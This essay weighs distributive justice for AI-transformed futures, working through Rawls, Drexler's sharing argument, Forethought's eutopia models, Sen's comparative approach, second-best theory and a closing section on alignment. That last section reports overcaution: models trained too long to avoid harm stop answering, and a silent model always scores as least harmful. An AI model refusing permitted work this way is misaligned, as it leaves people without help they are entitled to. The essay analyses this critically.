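The list of options is easier to improve. Anyone who thinks a better policy is missing can propose it, and the choosers can compare it with the others. The list should also include leaving things as they are, if that is still possible. The harvesting experiments had no option of going without the AI. Leaving out this option did no harm there because the AI could only add trees, but it would matter for an AI that replaced some people's jobs.

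### Giving up what people already have

A member of the group with 30 units might accept that a cautious person would choose 10/10/10 behind the veil, and still ask why that is a reason to give up 20 units. Rawls answers that the 30 units depend partly on talent and family background, which nobody earned, and on institutions that everyone helps maintain. The rich could not have as much without the others' cooperation, so they can't treat their holdings as something they brought to the agreement.

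Under that answer, people behind the veil can still consider the pain of losing things, because they know general facts about psychology, including how people build their lives around what they have. Suppose a reform would move society from 4/20/30 to 12/20/24, raising the average from 18 to 18.7. If the pain of loss makes the richest group's drop of 6 units as bad as a drop of 9, the average after the reform is only 17.7, and Harsanyi's chooser would keep the present arrangement or introduce the reform slowly. Rawls's chooser would go ahead, because the worst-off group still rises from 4 to 12. In both cases, present holdings count only because losing them hurts.

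People who have lost out in the past may also object to the veil. In Neuman's summary of the criticism, telling people to forget their race may also mean telling them to forget what racism did to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* notes a related complaint, associated with the philosopher Charles Mills, that Rawls neglected how to correct past and continuing injustice. Rawls's choosers assume that everyone will comply with the principles they pick, so they have little reason to plan how to repair wrongs.

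A defender can reply that the choosers need to forget only who they are and can still know that such wrongs happen. Someone who might turn out to be a victim of theft has good reason to want a principle of compensation, so the choosers could agree that stolen land should be returned. Once the veil is lifted, a court can look at the full history to find out whose land was stolen. An AI following this principle would also need records of who took what from whom.

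## Abundant futures measured from today and from the best possible

A rich group loses when its society redistributes a fixed amount of wealth. If AI made the society a thousand times richer, every group could end up with more than it has now. That future would be a huge improvement on today, but it might still miss out on almost all of the value that humanity could have achieved.

The same future can look good compared with today and poor compared with the best possible future. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes a *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

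Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a long continuation of today's world 1, common-sense utopia 100 and the best achievable future 10,000. Common-sense utopia is then 100 times as good as a continuation of today's world, but 1% as good as the best achievable future. These numbers are invented, but *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best future.

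### Drexler's case for sharing

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, compares AI-enabled futures with the status quo. He made his argument in a 2018 talk and in an article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He calls an outcome "Paretotopian" if it is nearly a Pareto improvement over the status quo, with almost everyone better off. Drexler thinks rivals who understood how far AI could expand their resources would have much less reason to fight over resources.

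The following example uses his growth rates. Countries A and B start with 50 units each.

| Total after growth | Even split (A/B) | A takes 90% (A/B) | Shares for A that leave both better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no growth) | 50/50 | 90/10 | None |
| 150 (50% growth) | 75/75 | 135/15 | 33% to 67% |
| 100,000 (thousandfold growth) | 50,000/50,000 | 90,000/10,000 | 0.05% to 99.95% |

If the total grows by half and A takes 90% of it, B loses most of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves B with 200 times its original resources.

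That explains why B might tolerate a greedy neighbour, but not why A would accept half. Drexler answers that extra resources matter less to people who already have a lot. He represents this with a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same. If resources grow a thousandfold, an even split is worth about 10 doublings to A, and a 90% share is worth about 10.8. By trying to take 90%, A would risk a large gain for a slightly larger one.

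However, the extra 0.8 does not shrink as the total grows. Moving from 50% to 90% is worth 0.85 doublings whether the economy has grown by half or a thousandfold. Drexler accepts in a footnote that a fixed logarithmic scale has this result. He replies that someone with $100,000 a year would care far more about reaching $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. That is plausible, but his argument doesn't need it if fighting puts the growth itself at risk. The next table shows how likely A must be to succeed in taking 90% for the attempt to beat an even split.

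| If the attempt fails, A gets | 50% growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| What it has today | 41% | 92% |
| 10% of the new total | 73% | 73% |

Abundance makes greed a very bad bet if A would lose all the growth in a failed attempt, but it makes no difference if A would still get the smaller share. Drexler's argument is therefore strong for conflicts that could destroy the new wealth, such as a nuclear war, and weak for lawsuits, lobbying or a race to claim resources, where the loser still gets rich.

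The argument also works only if the parties consider the whole expansion at once. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings. If A and B negotiated each doubling separately, and A lost only that round's growth if an attempt failed, A would need just a 54% chance of success. The status quo would move up after every round, so the gains already made would no longer be at stake. Drexler also recognises this and stresses that his case concerns what is in effect a single decision about a transformative change.

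Growth alone doesn't satisfy a wish to outrank or control others. In the talk, Drexler imagined a world where billionaires stay on top and build starships while the poorest have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who already have high rank, but not those who want to rise. A country with nine times its neighbour's resources could also use them to conquer that neighbour. Drexler believes that purely defensive military systems could keep unequal countries safe from each other, but says the idea needs more investigation. Until someone shows that such systems would work, a government that fears its neighbour has a reason to fight for a larger share, however rich both become.

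### The best feasible future as a standard

Moorhouse and MacAskill instead compare futures with a *best feasible future*, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. A *near-best* future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of that future's value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50%. The common-sense utopia in the example has 1%, so it is neither.

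Forethought defines these percentages through gambles, with extinction at 0% and the best feasible future at 100%. A future is worth 50% if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Someone who values common-sense utopia at 1% must therefore prefer a 2% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such conclusions are unintuitive, but they conclude that views of this kind are probably right.

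MacAskill uses the scale to compare making survival more likely with improving the future that survivors get, which he calls flourishing. For illustration, he assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be worth 10% of the best possible. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

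| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The first row is an addition to MacAskill's figures. It shows that there is more to gain from flourishing than from survival only if humanity is further from the best future than from certain survival.

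Nobody can fully solve either problem, so the 72 points measure how much is missing, not how much anyone could recover. Treating them as an available gain would be a version of Demsetz's nirvana fallacy. MacAskill avoids this by calling the difficulty of making progress on flourishing the strongest argument against his position, and he therefore puts the two kinds of work only in the same range of priority. A fairer comparison uses small steps. Reducing the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% adds 0.1 points, and so does raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 10.125%. However, it is usually easier to tell whether an action makes extinction less likely than whether it makes the next million years slightly better.

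### Why most futures may fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single mistake could spoil an otherwise excellent future, and that the people living in it might never notice. They give the treatment of digital minds as an example. If the law regards these minds as software, enormous numbers of them may have much worse lives than necessary. If it gives them full voting rights and they multiply quickly, they may soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A society could also be wrong about how many people there should be, what makes a life go well, or who should own other star systems.

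Their model represents such issues as factors that multiply. Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product. These three invented futures have five factors each:

| Future | Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at everything | 0.8 five times | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| One serious flaw | 0.95 four times, then 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Mediocre throughout | 0.65 five times | 0.65 | 0.12 |

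The nearly perfect future with one flaw is worth less than the mediocre one, despite its higher average. A future that scores 0.8 on all five factors reaches only a third of the maximum value. To reach half, it needs about 0.87 on every factor, and to reach 90% it needs about 0.98.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then let the five scores vary independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A future's overall score is the product of the five. The average is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best feasible future, defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64. A mostly-great future must score at least half that, 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures do.

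This result depends heavily on multiplying the scores. If value were the average of the same five random scores, about 62% of futures would be mostly great. The result also assumes that the scores are independent. If a society that did well on one issue did equally well on the others, multiplying would make about 13% of futures mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of a person who has everything except relief from severe depression. That person's life may be closer to the typical life than to the best. This is convincing for depression, which affects nearly everything else a person does. But a society with little variety and great happiness may have more of one good thing and less of another, in which case adding would be more accurate.

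Whether the target is narrow also depends on one's moral view. A *fussy* view counts very few likely futures as mostly great, perhaps fewer than one in a hundred, while an *easygoing* view counts many. These likelihoods assume that humanity survives but tries no harder than today to find and pursue what is best. The most obvious fussy view holds that value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

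Someone who finds this absurd may prefer a view on which value has an upper limit that a few good worlds nearly reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such views are also fussy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity contributes so little that each extra unit of good still counts almost fully. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, whether the view is fussy depends on how it treats suffering and other bads.

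One version scores goods and bads separately and then adds the results. If common-sense utopia around one star is halfway to the upper limit, then an equally large amount of suffering is halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars, with one star's worth of suffering among them, therefore gets at most half the possible value. The other version subtracts bads from goods first and applies the limit to the difference. It is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it gives strange results. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled the goods elsewhere, adding one star's worth of utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

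That objection has some force, but it applies almost equally to the first version, in which one bad star system among 10²² cancels half the value of everything else. Both versions let a tiny change have a huge effect. Someone with easygoing intuitions could reasonably conclude that nobody has found the right formula yet, and that the failure of these two is weak evidence that the target is narrow.

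### Futures worse than extinction

The factors in the model are never negative, so their product can't be either. Yet a civilisation could spread suffering on a vast scale, and many people would consider that worse than extinction. Moorhouse said in a 2026 response to readers' questions about the essays that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them unimportant or very unlikely. MacAskill tentatively gives bads 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods, but expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bads.

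The comparison between survival and flourishing also depends on whether some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the average future after survival has 10% of the value of the best one. That average might come from futures worth 25% in four cases out of five and −50% in the fifth. Replacing the negative futures with ones of zero value would then raise expected value by 8 points without improving any good future, while making survival certain would raise it by 2. If the average were −5%, making survival certain would lower expected value by 1 point. Anyone who uses these calculations to set priorities should therefore settle whether the average future is better than extinction before asking how far it falls short of the best.

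### Small percentages and large gambles

Describing a good future as a percentage of the best possible one can also be misleading. Moorhouse accepted this, writing that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren but might be far better than today's world, and that all the joy in it would be real. This corrects the impression but doesn't solve the practical problem, because a low percentage still implies that people should accept enormous gambles to do better.

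One reader asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that humanity will probably miss, instead of making reliable improvements to existing society. Moorhouse thought it fairly plausible that the plan most likely to produce a great future could be a bad one. For example, it might mean concentrating power and hoping that whoever held it would choose well. He explained that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding the plan with the highest expected value, and that even that plan is not necessarily the right one.

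Moorhouse hoped that people who aim for great futures and people who improve on the default would mostly want the same things, since both have reason to oppose concentrated power. They might still disagree about space. For example, a treaty could divide all reachable galaxies equally among the people now alive and make trade in them difficult. This would be as Paretotopian as any agreement could be when measured from today, because everyone would get more than they could ever have earned. Forethought points out that many of those resources would go to people who had no use for them or would waste them, and that the first division may cover nearly everything humanity will ever own. The treaty could therefore fall far short of the best future, permanently losing most of what was possible.

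### The zero and the top of the scale

A percentage also requires agreement on what counts as 0% and 100%. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, today's world 40, a proposed future 60 and the best future 100. The proposed future achieves 60% of the best future's value, so it counts as mostly great. If today's world were the zero instead, it would achieve 20 of a possible 60 units, or 33%, and would no longer count as mostly great. Extinction is a sensible zero for comparing survival with flourishing, but today's world is a reasonable zero for measuring how much of the possible progress a policy would bring.

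Estimates of the best possible future can change even when the lives being judged stay the same. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who valued futures in proportion to resources would have had to divide common-sense utopia's score, as a percentage of the best possible future, by the same factor, although life in it would have been exactly as good as before.

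Such changes don't affect how a single moral view ranks the options, because dividing every value by a larger number doesn't change their order. They matter to someone who is unsure which view is right and wants to average several. Forethought compares a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table uses the essay's illustrative values for three moral views, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. For the dystopia, it uses the value of the worst feasible future.

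| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no limit | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Value has an upper and a lower limit | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Value has only an upper limit | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

With equal weight on each view, the cautious plan averages 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible, partly because the astronomers' discovery would then have removed nearly all of the unlimited view's influence. A method that matches the views on particular goods and bads rates the ambitious plan far above the cautious one, and a third method rates the two about equally. The choice between the plans can therefore depend on how someone scales the views,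 even after they have settled every probability and given each view the same credence.

### Ranking without a picture of the ideal

Rawls thought that philosophers should first work out what a perfectly just society would be like (*ideal theory*), because only then could they deal systematically with actual injustice (*non-ideal theory*). The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagreed. According to openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice*, he argues that the ideal is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing real societies. Someone who believes that the Mona Lisa is the most perfect picture in the world still doesn't know whether a Picasso is better than a Van Gogh, and people can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing the height of Everest. In *Justice and the world*, Sen wants questions of justice to focus on what happens to people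 instead of on perfect institutions.

Judging a society by how closely it resembles the ideal, as a defender of ideal theory might still propose, can fail. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956 with their *theory of second best*. If an economy can't meet one of the several conditions for being as efficient as possible, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

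Suppose the only maker of a chemical charges a high price and pollutes a river. In the ideal, several makers would compete and pay a tax equal to the damage they cause. Buyers would pay up to 100 for the first unit and 1 less for each unit after that. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 30 worth of damage.

| Arrangement | Units made | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| One maker, no tax | 40 | 1,200 |
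| Competition, no tax | 80 | 800 |
| One maker, tax | 25 | 938 |
| Competition and tax | 50 | 1,250 |

The arrangement with neither competition nor a pollution tax is better than an arrangement with only one of them. The high price already holds pollution down, so competition alone leads to far too much production, while a tax on top of the high price leads to far too little. A regulator who ranked arrangements by how many ideal features they had would wrongly place the one with neither below those with one.

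Such a regulator could instead measure the distance from the ideal in net benefit, which gives the right order. But the ideal is then redundant, because the regulator can compare 1,200 with 800 without calculating 1,250. The percentages in the Better Futures essays work the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to the 50% threshold, since going from 10% to 20% of the best is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%. Within a single moral view, the choice between two policies depends on which has more value, and the best feasible future serves only as the unit of measurement.

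The ideal is still useful for finding options. A regulator who tried one reform at a time, and kept only those that helped, would reject both competition and the tax and stay at 1,200. Someone who had worked out the last row would know to introduce them together. The gain in this example is only 50, but in a whole society it could be large. The philosopher Gerald Gaus described a harder version, "the Choice", in which the nearest improvement leads away from the best society, so pursuing the best means giving up a fairly certain gain for a distant and uncertain one.

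Nobody can calculate the last row for a civilisation, as they can for a chemical with two known faults, and technology and moral opinion may change a lot before people get there. MacAskill accepts this, and thinks we should act as though we have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He proposes aiming instead for *viatopia*, a condition from which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they are. It would probably involve very little risk of catastrophe, many moral views flourishing side by side, and careful, reflective decisions that keep many futures open. This answers much of the complaint against distant ideals, because people can often tell whether a policy closes off options without knowing which option is best. But they still have to decide how much present benefit to give up to keep an option open, which requires at least a rough idea of how good the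 best options could be.

### AI alignment as a test case

Pattison (2025) argues in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* that AI developers have already shown that progress doesn't require an ideal. When they train a language model on human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better or less harmful one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developers use its scores to adjust the first. Nobody has to describe a perfectly just AI. Developers also fix failures as they discover them, and their rules mostly list things to avoid.

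Pattison contrasts this with earlier work on fairness, which often began with an ideal and ran into second-best problems. In a perfectly just world, race would make no difference to a loan or a job, so some developers removed it from their data. The models then relied on postcodes, names and employment histories that correlate with race. Developers found it harder to detect and correct this discrimination without the data on race.

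Some developers now give their models written principles. Pattison doesn't think this is a return to ideal theory, because the principles are mostly broad warnings against harm. Anthropic described its first set as ad hoc and developed many of its principles by trial and error. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* also proposes doing without an ideal target, and treats an AI system's failures as behaviour that doesn't suit the context.

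A revised version of Pattison's article, published in 2026, calls alignment "rare, high-stakes evidence against the priority of ideal theory". Alignment is good evidence for the more modest claim that comparison can bring improvement without an ideal. By comparing answers, developers have made models harder to trick into helping with crimes or producing hate speech. But nearly everyone agrees that answers of that kind are bad, and Rawls never denied that people can recognise slavery as unjust before they have a theory of justice. He thought an ideal was necessary for dealing with injustice systematically, including where judgements conflict, and improvement in the easy cases is only weak evidence against that view.

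Pattison also reports that models trained for too long to avoid harm stop answering, and takes this as a sign that they learn to avoid bad outcomes without learning an ideal of justice. The example also shows the problem with comparing answers on only one kind of value, since a model that says nothing will always rank as the least harmful. Developers have to count helpfulness as well and decide how much of it is worth a given risk. They can do that without describing a perfect assistant, so the example supports Sen more than Rawls, but comparing answers isn't enough to determine which values to compare them on.

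Pattison names three situations in which ideals may still help: planning over periods too long for human feedback, promoting good outcomes instead of preventing harm, and settling deep moral conflicts between cultures. Long-range planning is the clearest case, because the method Pattison praises relies on correcting mistakes after they appear. A developer can release a chatbot, see what goes wrong and fix the next version, but a treaty that divides the galaxies may be impossible to revise, so its negotiators have much more reason to ask beforehand what the best division would be.
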